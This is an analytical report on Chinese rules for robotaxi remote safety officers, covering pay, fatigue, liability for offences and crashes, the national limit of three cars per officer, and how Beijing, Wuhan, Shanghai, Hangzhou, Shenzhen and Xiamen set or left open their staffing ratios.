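There is little reliable information about what remote officers earn or how long they spend at their consoles. The best first-hand account comes from Apollo Go staff in Wuhan who ride in the cars to test them. According to Sixth Tone, Baidu recruits safety operators from driving instructors and examiners, ride-hailing drivers, veterans and vehicle quality inspectors.

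One of them, Li Cheng, had worked as a driving examiner and later drove for a ride-hailing app, earning 200 to 300 yuan a day after fuel for eight to twelve hours' work. Li earned "roughly the same" at Apollo Go, but the work was steadier, came with insurance and ended with the shift. At 22 working days a month, that would be 4,400 to 6,600 yuan a month. Remote officers may earn more or less, since their job needs different skills and does not put them on the road.

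Their working conditions also differ, which affects safety. A tester in a car watches one road and feels every movement, while a remote officer may spend hours looking at several screens on which almost nothing happens, then have to react at once. Training under the 2025 standard covers the dangers of fatigue, but neither that standard nor the C-ITS one limits shift length or requires breaks. Shanghai's draft rules don't limit shift length either. The planned robotaxi standard would let an unwell officer hand over to a colleague, but this would help with fatigue only if officers notice that they are tired and feel free to admit it.

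### Responsibility for offences and crashes

China's Road Traffic Safety Law, which took effect in 2004, was written for cars with human drivers. Cities have passed their own regulations on intelligent connected vehicles. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) reported that Wuhan's regulations would take effect in March 2025 and Beijing's in April, while Guangzhou's were awaiting review by the provincial legislature.

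On 25 August 2026, China's national legislature began considering a revised traffic law with a chapter on automated cars. The manufacturer or importer would be responsible for a car's traffic offences while its automated driving function is active, according to 吴 (2026), in *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律*. A company that claimed the function was unrelated to the offence would have to prove it.

Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, supports the change, arguing in China Youth Daily's *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (2026) that rules based on a driver's fault no longer fit when the system is driving. The proposal was still at its first reading, with 30 days for public comment from 28 August (任, 2026, *道交法修订草案征求意见已公布*), so lawmakers could still change it.

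The coned-off lane shows how the proposal might work for a robotaxi, since crossing a solid line can be an offence. If the software crosses the line by itself, the manufacturer is the first to be held responsible. If a remote officer suggests the route and the software follows it, the function is still active, so the manufacturer would again be held responsible first. It could try to prove that the officer's bad advice caused the offence, but this would be difficult because the software made the decision to follow that advice.

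If the officer steers the car across the line, the automated function is presumably off, so the ordinary rules apply and the driver is responsible. It is much less certain that a person in an office counts as the driver. China's automation standard uses the term "remote driver", but the standard is a technical classification and imposes no penalties. The press accounts of the proposal describe no special rule for remote officers, so it is unclear whether one could receive a fine or penalty points for an offence committed from a console.

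"Manufacturer" is also an awkward term for this industry. FAW made Baidu's 2020 test cars, while Baidu supplied the driving software and remote service. A rule aimed at the carmaker could make FAW liable for an error in Baidu's software. The companies could divide the cost by contract, and Shanghai's draft rules would require joint applicants to agree in writing on how to divide liability for harm.

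Liability to pay for a crash is separate from liability for an offence. *自动驾驶责任入法，试点城市要补哪些能力？*, from the commentary site 雨前产经观察 (2026), cautions that the proposal should not be read as making carmakers pay all crash compensation. The proposal would extend compulsory traffic insurance to automated cars and leave the details to the central government. Shanghai's draft adds commercial insurance or a compensation guarantee, as well as cover for passengers. An injured cyclist could therefore claim compensation even if the companies were still disputing fault.

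The remote officer's personal legal responsibility is the least settled. Shanghai's draft requires the officer to act immediately in an emergency but sets no penalty for reacting too late. Nearly all its sanctions apply to the company. Officials can summon the company and its staff and demand improvements, for example if the company failed to provide the required safety officers. They can suspend a company that does not comply, and they can end a company's tests or service after a serious crash or a deliberate cover-up.

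Such a case would depend heavily on records. Police could obtain data from the car under the national proposal, and Shanghai's draft requires companies to upload sensor, movement and control data after events such as collisions and system failures. Those data should help show whether the software or a person was driving. Shanghai's required data do not include how many other cars the officer was watching at the time. Without that figure, investigators could not easily tell a careless officer from one whose employer had assigned too many cars.

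## The national rule of three cars per remote officer

The transport ministry's trial guidelines, dated 21 November 2023 and announced on 5 December, set a national limit of three cars per remote officer. Read literally, the sentence that sets this limit does not cover any robotaxi now on Chinese roads, because it allows remote officers only for Level 5 taxis and today's robotaxis are Level 4.

### What the staffing clause requires

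The guidelines apply to buses, taxis, long-distance coaches and goods vehicles. Buses and coaches must have a driver or safety officer on board, whatever their level of automation. Goods vehicles must have one "in principle", which leaves room for exceptions. Taxis at Levels 3 and 4 must carry a safety officer.

A Level 5 taxi may run without company staff on board if safety is assured and the city government approves. The taxi must stay within designated areas, and the company must have at least one remote officer for every three vehicles. The approval must come from the government of a "city divided into districts", a category that includes China's larger cities, and a local transport bureau cannot grant it alone.

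The Chinese Ministry of Transport also requires safety officers to be able to take control of the vehicle and handle emergencies. The clause first describes a safety officer as a person on board and does not repeat this requirement for remote officers. The requirement presumably applies to them too, because otherwise the clause would not require them to have any training.

The meaning of "taking control" is less clear for someone in an office. It could mean driving the car over the network, or only ordering it to pull over. Pony.ai's assistants would not qualify under the stricter reading, because the company says they have no direct control over its cars. The wording of the guidelines weakly supports the looser reading. They list remote control commands "if any" among the data a car must record, so the ministry may have expected that some cars would never receive one.

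The guidelines give no reason for choosing three. They cite no trial, accident data or study of how many screens a person can watch.

### What changed from the 2022 draft

The ministry's consultation draft of August 2022 did not limit how many vehicles one remote officer could oversee. For every type of vehicle, it required a driver at Levels 3 and 4 and "a remote driver or safety officer" at Level 5.

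| Vehicle | August 2022 draft | November 2023 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi, Level 3 or 4 | Driver | One safety officer on board |
| Taxi, Level 5 | Remote driver or safety officer, with no ratio | Remote officers allowed with city approval, in designated areas, at no less than 1:3 |
| Bus or coach | Driver at Levels 3 and 4, remote driver or safety officer at Level 5 | One driver or safety officer on board at every level |
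| Goods vehicle | Same as for buses and coaches | Safety officer on board "in principle" |

The final guidelines therefore restricted remote staffing considerably. They also added two requirements for safety officers: taking control of the vehicle and holding a professional transport qualification. The draft had expected safety officers to handle emergencies but did not mention taking control, and it had required the qualification only from drivers.

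The ministry relaxed other parts of its plans. Its draft would have required companies to keep routes away from schools, hospitals and large shopping centres, suspend service in severe weather such as snow and ice, and carry at least five million yuan in third-party insurance per vehicle. The guidelines contain none of these requirements. A taxi service that had to avoid every school and hospital would hardly work in a city centre, so dropping that rule made robotaxis more practical even as the ministry limited how many cars each remote officer could oversee.

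### Why Level 4 taxis run with nobody on board

The ministry seems to have distinguished Level 4 from Level 5 taxis deliberately. The guidelines cite the national standard on automation levels by number and name Levels 3, 4 and 5 separately, and the staffing clause treats Level 4 and Level 5 taxis differently in consecutive sentences. The simplest solution to the puzzle would be that the ministry used "fully automated" loosely, to mean any car without a driver, but that fits poorly with this wording. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the guidelines into English, does summarise the exception as one for "driverless taxis".

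A better explanation is that the guidelines do not apply to most existing fleets. This is an inference, and the ministry does not confirm it in the guidelines. They define "autonomous vehicles" as vehicles that, among other things, the industry ministry has admitted through "product access", the national approval that lets a manufacturer produce and sell a model. Most robotaxis instead reached the road under the 2021 national rules on testing and demonstration. In Tianjin, for example, a company operating under those rules submits a safety declaration, undergoes an outside evaluation and gets temporary number plates from the police, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide whose compiler prepared it with language models and warns that it is not authoritative.

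Several facts support this explanation. The 2022 draft did not mention product access, so the ministry added the condition during revision. The guidelines also require ordinary vehicle registration and number plates, which fits approved models better than test cars. The industry ministry first announced approvals under its programme for automated cars on 15 December 2025, for two Level 3 models. Pony.ai had announced fully driverless services in three cities the month before, so those services can't have depended on that programme.

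A service can charge fares and still fall under the testing rules. Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong, classifies paid rides with an empty driver's seat as a special kind of demonstration.

Shanghai's new rules, in force since 30 October 2026, make a similar distinction. According to the summary in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, they allow remote officers for Level 4 cars in testing and demonstration, but a car in commercial operation must be in the industry ministry's catalogue of approved products. Shanghai adopted these rules almost three years after the national guidelines, so they show only that one city now separates the two routes this way.

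There are reasons to doubt that the guidelines exclude test cars. The guidelines include an instruction to comply with the 2021 testing rules, which would be odd if they covered no test cars. That instruction appears in a passage about proof of insurance, however, so the ministry may only have wanted to borrow the insurance terms. The transport ministry's research academy, which received a copy of the guidelines from the ministry, later treated them as permission to use remote officers when it drafted its standard for demonstration services. "Product access" might also refer to the ordinary approval of the car model, without its automated system, in which case the guidelines would cover many more robotaxis.

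The 2022 draft already reserved remote staffing for Level 5, before the product-access condition existed. The condition can explain how Level 4 fleets escaped this restriction, but not why the ministry wanted it. Caution is a plausible motive, since a Level 5 car should be able to drive anywhere a human could.

If the inference is right, the national limit of three applies to most robotaxis only where a city has written the same figure into its own rules, as Shanghai has for Level 4 cars. If the inference is wrong, cities have been accepting the ministry's ratio while ignoring its restriction to Level 5.

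### Legal force and stricter local rules

Even where the guidelines apply, they have less legal force than a law. China's national legislature passes laws, the State Council issues administrative regulations, and ministries can issue formal rules, which rank below both. The General Office of the transport ministry issued the guidelines as an administrative document, which generally cannot create licences or penalties.

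The guidelines set no fine for giving an officer a fourth car. The 2022 draft listed failure to provide a required driver among the grounds on which officials could summon a company, publicise the problem and keep the service suspended until the company corrected it. The final version replaced that list with a general power to order the correction of "major safety hazards", and refers officials to existing laws on workplace safety, road traffic and road transport for any further action. An official relying on the guidelines alone would have to argue that assigning more than three cars per officer was such a hazard.

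Local authorities have more practical leverage because they control permits. They can also see the planned ratio, because the safety plans operators file with them must cover staffing. Before filing a plan, the operator has to put it through a professional review and a risk assessment.

Checking the ratio in daily service is harder. Cars must send key operating data to the company and the authorities in real time, but the ten items the guidelines list are about the car, such as its position, speed, control mode, video and faults. They do not include which officer is watching the car or how many other cars that officer is watching. A company could go from three cars per officer to six without any change in the data the guidelines specify.

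Local transport departments may demand more than the guidelines do, so a city can require one officer for every two cars, or one for each car. Shanghai starts with one officer per car for cars in testing and demonstration. The guidelines do not authorize local departments to allow more than three cars per officer.

A city's legislature may have more freedom than its transport department to allow more than three cars per remote officer. Local regulations must conform to higher law, but a ministry's guidelines are not higher law, so a looser local ratio might not formally violate that requirement. The guidelines do not address this possibility.

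### The 2023 pilot with an officer in the driver's seat

On 17 November 2023, four days before the date on the guidelines, the ministries for transport, industry, public security and housing launched a pilot for Level 3 and Level 4 automated car models that were ready for mass production. A carmaker and an operator had to apply together. Once the model had product approval, the operator could run it in a limited area.

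A driverless taxi service could not operate under the pilot's staffing rules. The ministries' implementation guide for the pilot, *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）* (2023), requires a safety officer in the driver's seat for both Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. The officer must watch the road while the system drives and take over when necessary.

Operators must also employ people to monitor the cars from a central platform. If a monitor sees that the driving system has failed or the car has left its permitted area, the monitor warns the officer in the seat to intervene. If the officer refuses to act or cannot, the monitor reports this to the police. After a crash, the monitor must call the police if the officer has not done so. The guide sets no limit on how many cars each monitor may watch.

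The pilot has a clearer sanction than the transport guidelines. An operator that does not provide the required safety officers or monitors must suspend its cars, correct the problem and apply to resume. The guide also makes the officer in the seat responsible for traffic offences under existing law, unless the police can establish that the driving system caused them.

In an analysis published a week after the transport ministry announced its guidelines, 段志超, 王雨婷, 胡敏喆 and colleagues (2023) at the Chinese law firm Han Kun thought that robotaxi companies could in theory apply as operators. But they said it was unresolved whether the pilot would connect with the demonstration and commercial robotaxi services already running. Their uncertainty is consistent with two separate routes to the road, but it does not confirm that the ministries intended them.

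The pilot moved slowly. The ministries named the first nine groups of companies in June 2024, and the Level 3 approvals of December 2025 went to two passenger cars, a Changan Deepal and an Arcfox. The pilot guide requires companies that carry passengers commercially to follow the transport ministry's safety rules, so an approved Level 4 taxi would need someone on board under both the pilot guide and the transport guidelines.

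### The mandatory standard from July 2027

A national safety standard for automated cars, GB 44721-2026, will make product approval more important. China's standards authorities approved it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles, as Xinhua's 唐诗凝 and 周圆 (2026) reported in *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布*. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024. *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the new standard as a legally binding minimum for market access.

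The system must drive at least as safely as a qualified, attentive human driver, according to the industry ministry's statement, which 内蒙古新闻网 (2026) republished. The standard also specifies when and how a car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Inspectors will examine the manufacturer's safety management and safety file, and outside laboratories will test the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads. CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that the rules require an override for deactivating the system.

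The ministry's statement does not mention remote staff or ratios. TechNode reports, without describing the requirements, that the published text of the standard covers remote assistance. Neither mentions a maximum number of cars per person. Such a limit would be somewhat out of place in a standard about what manufacturers build, because the company that runs the service decides staffing. Requirements for remote assistance could still affect the remote operator's job, for instance if they governed what a car does while it waits for an answer.

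The transport guidelines allow remote staffing only for Level 5 taxis. These taxis cannot be approved under the 2023 pilot or the new standard, because neither covers Level 5.

This could become a practical problem after July 2027. If a company gets national approval for a Level 4 robotaxi under the new standard and moves it from demonstration into ordinary commercial service, the car would clearly meet the product-access condition in the transport guidelines. On this reading, the staffing clause would then require a safety officer on board, while an identical car still running as a demonstration could have a remote officer and so need fewer staff.

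The transport ministry could remove the conflict by extending the remote option to Level 4. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, which describes the rules as of 21 November 2026, still lists the 2023 trial guidelines and records no revision. The guidelines have no expiry date. In October 2026 the ministry published a separate guide to digital technology in transport, which lists the supervision of automated passenger services as one of 23 uses. That guide does not authorise new services or override existing licensing and safety requirements.

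## City rules in Beijing, Wuhan and elsewhere, and how they changed

Published city rules give little support for assigning one remote officer to 20 or 30 cars. Shanghai and Hangzhou both start at one officer per car and let companies with good records apply to assign more cars to each officer. Shanghai allows at most three cars per officer, the same number as in the national guidelines, while Hangzhou sets no upper limit. A consultation draft from a Shenzhen district proposes four. Beijing began with a strict 1:1 rule in 2020, but its current ratio is unclear, as is Wuhan's.

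A published rule binds every company that applies for a permit, but the permit can add terms, including a ratio, that only the company and the officials see. News reports about permits tend to give the number of cars and the size of the area but not the number of remote staff. Beijing's record after 2020 consists mostly of such reports, so the dates when safety officers changed seats are much easier to establish than the number of cars each officer watched.

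### Beijing's first rule: one driver for one car

In November 2020 Beijing posted trial rules for road tests, *北京市自动驾驶车辆道路测试管理实施细则（试行）*. The rules created a category called "unmanned testing", in which the test driver could sit in the driver's seat, in another seat or at a remote station. Every car needed at least one test driver, and no driver could monitor more than one car at a time.

The company had to name a driver for each car before every test and have that person sign the test plan. If the car broke a traffic law or crashed, the police would treat the signer as its driver, even if the signer was in an office. This may explain the strict ratio, since it would be hard to hold someone responsible as the driver of five cars at once.

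Beijing also assumed remote driving when it wrote the rules. The remote equipment had to let the driver quickly switch the car out of automated mode and control it from a distance, and each driver needed at least 50 hours of practice at this. A 1:1 ratio suited this work because someone steering one car can't watch another.

A first application could cover no more than five cars. Baidu began with five in December 2020, so it needed five remote drivers when all the cars were on the road. A company could apply for more cars once its unmanned tests had passed 40,000 kilometres without an at-fault crash or a loss of control. City officials then decided how many to allow based on how much extra traffic the roads could take, and the company had to add remote drivers as its fleet grew.

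Beijing's 2020 rules also required test drivers to rest for at least half an hour for every two hours of testing. A company would have needed at least seven drivers to keep five cars on the road without a pause, so in practice the rule was stricter than a 1:1 ratio suggests. Shanghai's draft rules and the two industry training standards do not require a break.

These were tests rather than a taxi service, and to qualify, a company needed more than 30,000 kilometres of earlier road tests and a good result on a closed track. Companies needed separate permission to carry passengers, and had to use a test driver at every stage of the passenger tests.

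### The officer changes seats

Beijing removed the safety officer from cars carrying the public step by step. In October 2021, according to 环球网's *真无人驾驶“出租车”开始载客*, the city set out three stages for moving the officer: from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, then to the back seat, and finally to a remote station. China Daily's *Beijing Enters into Robotaxi Commercialization* (2023) instead lists the steps as an officer in the driver's seat, an officer in the front passenger seat, and no company staff in the car.

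Beijing first let cars carry passengers with the driver's seat empty in April 2022. Thai PBS World's *China green-lights self-driving passenger vehicles in Beijing* reported that the permission covered 14 cars, each with a safety supervisor in the front passenger seat. Baidu and Pony.ai were among the companies with permits. In November 2022 the supervisor moved to the back seat.

At the end of 2022 both companies entered the remote stage, at first without passengers. Pony.ai tested ten cars in the Yizhuang area for three months from 30 December. It told 环球网 that the cars had handled junctions, narrow roads, rain, snow and sandstorms without an accident. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and serious crashes are rare even among human drivers.

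In March 2023 the two companies received permits to carry passengers in cars with no staff on board. Beijing E-Town (2023), the development zone that covers Yizhuang, called these its first permits for "remote-controlled unmanned driving". Each company could deploy ten cars within 60 square kilometres.

The March permits started the demonstration application stage, and 环球网 reported that rides were free for the time being. Beijing did not let the companies charge for rides until September, when the regular paid service began. China Daily (2023) was therefore premature in calling the March permits an approval of "commercial operation".

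| Date | Where the officer sat | Cars | Officers per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Remote station, tests only | 5 (Baidu) | One, under the published rule |
| April 2022 | Front passenger seat | 14 in the first batch | One, because the officer was on board |
| November 2022 | Back seat | Unclear | One, because the officer was on board |
| December 2022 | Remote station, tests only | 10 (Pony.ai) | Unclear |
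| March 2023 | Remote station, free rides | 10 per company | Unclear |
| September 2023 | Remote station, paid rides | Unclear | Unclear |

As long as the safety officer rode in the car, the ratio of officers to vehicles had to be one to one. It could vary only in the last stage, once officers no longer had to ride in the car, and public sources do not give the ratio for that stage.

### Beijing's ratio since 2023

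If the 2020 rule still applied in March 2023, each company needed ten officers on duty for its ten cars. Moving the officers to an office would then have saved no labour and would only have shown that the cars could run with nobody on board.

But the 2020 rule may not have applied. Beijing had since set up a "policy pilot zone" for automated cars. The plan for it, *北京市智能网联汽车政策先行区总体实施方案*, let the zone's managers write and enforce their own rules on road tests, decide on applications, and set the number of test cars based on how much traffic the roads could bear. The zone covered 225 square kilometres around Yizhuang, Daxing airport and about 143 kilometres of expressway, so the remote-stage permits fell inside it. Its managers could have allowed two or three cars per officer without a change to the city-wide rule.

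The plan makes such a relaxation plausible but doesn't show that it happened. It contains no ratio. It encourages officials in general terms to experiment and promises tolerance for honest mistakes. A zone with such encouragement might well have loosened the 1:1 rule early, but it might also have kept the rule while the fleets were small, because ten officers per company is not a great burden.

Beijing's regulation on automated vehicles, passed by the local legislature, has been in force since April 2025. The consultation draft of June 2024, *北京市自动驾驶汽车条例（征求意见稿）*, covered cars at Levels 3 to 5 and confined them to areas and roads chosen by the city government. Under the draft, the city's economy and information technology department would run the system jointly with the transport department and the traffic police. It is unclear whether the final regulation contains a staffing ratio. Local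 laws of this kind usually leave such details to the departments that carry them out, which can change the details without legislative approval.

Under one clause, national laws, administrative regulations and State Council provisions override the draft where they differ from it. The transport ministry's guidelines are none of these, so the clause would not have required Beijing to follow the limit of three. City officials might follow it anyway to avoid a dispute with the ministry.

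### Wuhan

No published operator-to-vehicle ratio has been found for Wuhan at any stage of the service, in either its testing or commercial pilot rules. It is also unclear whether the city's regulation on intelligent connected vehicles, which took effect in March 2025, sets one. With a published ratio, Wuhan would probably be the best place to test whether cities raised their caps on vehicles per operator as fleets grew, because Apollo Go had enough cars there for more than a hundred to freeze at once in March 2026.

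Wuhan's officials may have been working to the national ratio of 1:3, but the evidence is indirect and weak. Four of the people who drafted the planned standard for remote officers worked for Wuhan's transport bureau or the city's test-management company. In the drafting notes of January 2025, the China Academy of Transportation Sciences (交通运输部科学研究院) quoted the national 1:3 clause and no local figure. However, the notes concern a standard for the whole country, so the academy had no particular reason to list local ratios.

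In response to the March outage, Wuhan officials are planning a phased return of Apollo Go's commercial service, so the company is in effect repeating some of the permit stages. This gives officials considerable control over how many cars are on the road. Their known response does not involve the operator-to-vehicle ratio, so it is unclear how many cars each remote operator may watch when service resumes.

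Anyone who reports that Wuhan changed its ratio should be able to name the document and its date. Without these, the claim could equally describe what the city permitted or what Baidu told a journalist about its own staffing.

### Shanghai: up to three cars on application

Shanghai's position is much clearer. Its new rules have been in force since 30 October 2026. The details here come from the consultation draft, which leaves the dates blank but contains the full wording on staffing. The adopted text may differ in places.

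For Level 4 cars with no officer on board, the ratio of officers to cars is "in principle" 1:1. A company can apply to change it based on how its cars have performed. If the city's working group agrees, the company may assign each officer up to three cars.

The draft does not define good performance. It sets no minimum distance or maximum number of interventions for this step, so the working group has to judge each case. The group can use the data that companies must upload after safety events. Technical staff assess those data for safety and reliability before a company moves to the next stage of testing or demonstration.

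Officials can keep a company at one car per operator for as long as they like, but nothing in the draft lets them approve more than three, however well the company's cars perform. Unlike the national clause, the draft clause explicitly applies to Level 4 cars.

Shanghai combines the ratio with equipment and testing rules. A car with no officer on board must have both remote assistance and remote control. If the driving system fails or the car leaves the conditions it was designed for, the car must accept guidance and control commands from the remote platform, as well as emergency instructions from the traffic police. The company must also have a backup control link. Before removing the officer, it must test the car empty on a closed track and on public roads with an officer in the driver's seat.

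### Hangzhou: no upper limit

Hangzhou's *杭州市智能网联车辆创新应用管理实施办法*, in force since 7 July 2025, also starts at one remote officer per car for Level 4 and above. Unlike Shanghai, Hangzhou specifies what a company must do before it can ask for more cars per officer. The company must complete more than 100,000 kilometres of road tests or "innovative application", Hangzhou's term for trial and regular services. During that time, its cars must have had no serious traffic offences and no accidents caused by a vehicle fault or for which the company bore at least the main responsibility.

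The company may then apply for one officer to monitor "multiple" cars. The rules do not define "multiple", so their wording does not limit how many cars per officer the working group could approve.

This makes Hangzhou the most important exception to the general pattern. Officials there may assume that the national limit of three vehicles per operator applies without being restated, or they may have left the number open so that they could raise it as the technology improved. Only the approvals would show which explanation is right, and no public record of one has been found.

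The distance requirement is less strict than it looks. Hangzhou lets a company begin road tests with up to 50 cars of each model. If each covered 200 kilometres a day, 50 cars would reach 100,000 kilometres in ten days. The rules appear to count the company's total distance, and they do not restrict it to driving without an officer on board. They also leave open whether kilometres from other cities count. A clean record over 100,000 kilometres is some evidence of competence, but the distance is far too short to show, for example, how often the cars cause fatal crashes.

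Before a company tests cars with nobody on board in Hangzhou, each car must complete at least 1,000 kilometres and 240 hours with an officer inside. During that period, remote staff may trigger the car's safety response no more than once every 100 kilometres, which is once every four hours for a car averaging 25 kilometres an hour. Nobody may otherwise intervene before the car carries out its own minimal risk manoeuvre. The limit on remote triggers measures how often a car needs help, which matters more to the officer's remote workload than total distance does. But the limit applies before the officer leaves the car, and Hangzhou sets no equivalent when a company later applies for a looser ratio.

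Hangzhou also requires a "remote control" mode. The same sentence describes a car that can accept "guidance decisions and other control commands" from the remote platform. A company that only guides its cars could argue that it meets this description. Pony.ai, which has started deploying in Hangzhou, would find that wording easier to meet than Shanghai's, which makes remote assistance and remote control separate requirements.

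### Shenzhen: one car in testing, four in Longhua's pilot

Shenzhen has published two very different operator-to-vehicle ratios, for different stages and at different levels of government. The city's 2025 draft revision of its rules for road testing and demonstration application, *深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（修订征求意见稿）*, would require every car in an unmanned test or demonstration to have a safety officer who monitors it in real time and takes over in an emergency.

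The draft is most naturally read as requiring one officer per car, but it is less explicit than Beijing's 2020 rules because it does not forbid an officer from serving several cars. A company could argue that three cars sharing one officer each "have" an officer. Officials would probably reject that argument, since the sentence would then add almost nothing to the draft.

Shenzhen planned to approach passenger services cautiously and let goods vehicles go first. A company's first application could cover at most ten passenger-carrying cars or twenty goods vehicles. The company would have to complete 30,000 kilometres of ordinary tests and demonstrations before starting unmanned tests, and another 10,000 kilometres of unmanned tests before an unmanned demonstration. It would also have to begin on the simplest of four grades of road and qualify for each harder grade in turn.

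Once a company had started, it would be able to apply for more cars after only 1,000 kilometres of unmanned driving without a traffic offence or a crash for which it was mainly to blame. Ten cars each driving 200 kilometres a day would cover that distance in half a day. Beijing had required 40,000 kilometres in 2020.

Shenzhen may have adopted this revision with its June 2026 announcement on fully driverless vehicles, but the link is uncertain. It is also unclear whether the requirement of an officer for each car remained. Companies including Pony.ai were already running driverless cars in parts of Shenzhen by the time of the announcement.

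Shenzhen's districts run their own commercial pilots, which may account for the earlier start. Longhua, a district in the north of the city, drafted rules for one in *深圳市龙华区智能网联汽车商业化运营试点管理办法（试行）（征求意见稿）*, which would take effect in 2026. The draft would require at least one safety officer for every four driverless cars, to take over through a remote platform in an emergency. This 1:4 ratio is the only one in these texts looser than 1:3.

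Longhua would allow an operator-to-vehicle ratio of 1:4 from the first day, without requiring a period at 1:1 or a separate application. But applicants would need at least 24 months and a million kilometres of testing and demonstration, including 100,000 kilometres in Shenzhen, without a fatal or serious-injury crash for which they were responsible. Under one route into the driverless pilot, cars would first have to drive 5,000 kilometres or 1,200 hours in Longhua's ordinary pilot and average at least 100 kilometres between human takeovers.

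Longhua's draft does not mention the transport ministry's guidelines. It is based on Shenzhen's own regulation on intelligent connected vehicles and the city's testing rules. Longhua may have thought that the national limit did not apply to pilots, or may have overlooked it. The public consultation could also have led the district to change the number. The draft's ratio of four cars per officer is only one car above the national limit of three. A company with 300 cars on the road would need 75 officers on duty instead of 100, and at 1:30 it would need ten.

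The draft includes one useful enforcement tool, a quarterly form on which companies would list each officer and the number plates of the cars that officer is responsible for. Neither the national guidelines nor Shanghai's draft rules require companies to link officers to cars in this way. An inspector could use the form to spot an officer with ten cars, although it would not show who was at the console on a given night. Companies would also report how often people took over each car, where, and in what situations.

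### Xiamen keeps the driver in the car

Not every city lets a remote operator replace the driver in the car. 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026), a draft from the industry bureau of the south-eastern port of Xiamen, would require the driver to monitor the car from inside during testing, demonstration application and demonstration operation. The driver would need at least 50 hours of training. The company would also have to be able to monitor its cars remotely, in addition to having a driver in each one.

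Under these draft rules, a company in Xiamen could run a Level 4 taxi service but could not reduce the number of drivers. The draft is very different from the rules in Hangzhou and Longhua, although all three are based on the same national rules on road testing.

### The city rules side by side

| City | Document | Date | Status | Cars per remote officer | Condition for raising the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
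| Beijing | The 2020 rules on road tests | November 2020 | Trial rules, current status unclear | One | None |
| Beijing | Permits for the remote stage | March 2023 | Known from news and official reports | Unclear | Unclear |
| Beijing | Regulation on automated vehicles | April 2025 | In force | Unclear | Unclear |
| Wuhan | Regulation on intelligent connected vehicles | March 2025 | In force | Unclear | Unclear |
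| Hangzhou | The 2025 rules on innovative application | 7 July 2025 | In force | One at first, later "multiple" with no stated limit | 100,000 km with a clean record, then approval |
| Shanghai | Shanghai's draft rules | Draft undated, adopted rules from 30 October 2026 | Adopted, details here from the draft | One "in principle", at most three | Application based on actual performance, then approval |
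| Shenzhen | The city's draft revision on testing | 2025 | Consultation draft, outcome unclear | One, on the natural reading | None |
| Shenzhen, Longhua district | Longhua's draft on commercial pilots | 2026 | Consultation draft, outcome unclear | Four | None |
| Xiamen | 厦门市工信局's draft | 2026 | Consultation draft | No remote option | None |

### Did cities raise their caps?

No available evidence shows that any of these cities formally raised its cap. Showing that would take two versions of a city's rules with different numbers, or a public decision that let a company exceed the old limit. Some caps may still have been raised, since older versions of the rules might have been stricter. Hangzhou's 2025 rules replaced a 2023 version, Shanghai's replaced an earlier set, and Shenzhen's draft was meant to replace rules from 2022.

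The rules become looser over time, but they come from different authorities and apply to different permit stages. Beijing barred remote operators from monitoring several cars at once in 2020, the ministry allowed three in late 2023, Hangzhou allowed an unspecified number in 2025, and Longhua proposed four for 2026. Beijing's ban covered early tests, while Longhua's figure would apply to experienced companies charging fares, so an official could reasonably support both.

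Shanghai's and Hangzhou's procedures let a company go from one car per officer to several without the rules being amended. A press report that a company "moved from 1:1 to 1:3" in Shanghai could therefore be accurate even if the city's cap stayed the same.

Individual approvals cannot explain the ratios that companies report, except perhaps in Hangzhou. 虎嗅网 reported in September 2026 that Pony.ai had gone from 20 cars per remote officer to 30. Shanghai's working group could not approve either ratio under the draft, and even Longhua's proposal would allow far fewer cars per officer.

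At the end of November 2026, state media still treated the national limit of one remote officer per three vehicles as current. In *从“能跑”到“好用”，无人驾驶加速驶向现实生活*, Xinhua's 叶昊鸣 and 王聿昊 (2026) cited the limit and calculated that every 1,000 driverless cars would need more than 300 remote officers. China's internet regulator republished the article. The reporters noted that the clause applies to fully automated (Level 5) taxis, but their calculation extended it to driverless cars in general. They did not mention that companies reported far more vehicles per officer. If their figure is meant as a count of jobs, it is too low, because a 24-hour service with three shifts would need about 1,000 officers to keep 334 on duty.

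叶昊鸣 and 王聿昊 presented these posts partly as new employment. They cited October 2026 guidance in which the State Council's general office told officials to manage the pace of AI in labour-intensive industries and limit the harm to workers. Officials who worry about taxi drivers' jobs therefore have a reason to keep the number of vehicles per operator low, regardless of how many one person can monitor. There is no direct evidence that this concern has influenced any city's ratio.

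### What cities loosened instead

The documented changes to city rules concern almost everything except the operator-to-vehicle ratio. In April 2022, Beijing allowed robotaxis to run with no one in the driver's seat. Within a year it allowed them to run with no staff in the car, and six months after that it allowed fares for those rides. Operating hours also grew, as with WeRide's 24-hour service in Guangzhou.

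Service areas also expanded. In March 2025, WeRide and Pony.ai won approval for paid rides between Beijing E-Town and Beijing South railway station, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Autonomous Shuttle Services Debut Within Beijing's Third Ring Road* (2025). The two routes, of 16 and 29.3 kilometres, brought the first commercial robotaxis inside the Third Ring Road, where traffic is much denser than in Yizhuang. It is unclear whether those cars had staff on board. Pony.ai has since extended its driverless service in Shenzhen to Bao'an airport, Xinhua reported. Nationwide, cities have opened more than 57,000 kilometres of road to tests and demonstrations and issued over 20,000 permits for them, though these totals include delivery vans and other vehicles.

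Cities also began to allow larger fleets and to require less driving before companies could add cars. Beijing limited a first batch to five cars in 2020, and its first remote-stage passenger permits covered ten per company. Longhua's draft would let companies start with 30, and Hangzhou allows 50 of each model for road tests. Beijing required 40,000 kilometres of driving before a company could add cars. Longhua's draft would require 20,000, and Hangzhou requires either 10,000 kilometres or 1,200 hours. Beijing's distance requirement applied only to unmanned tests, so the comparison is rough.

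Shanghai's draft rules also let officials shorten the procedure for a company that has already qualified in another city, and Longhua would count driverless pilots elsewhere in Shenzhen as a qualification. A company with a good record can therefore build a large fleet in a new city much faster than Baidu or Pony.ai could in Yizhuang.

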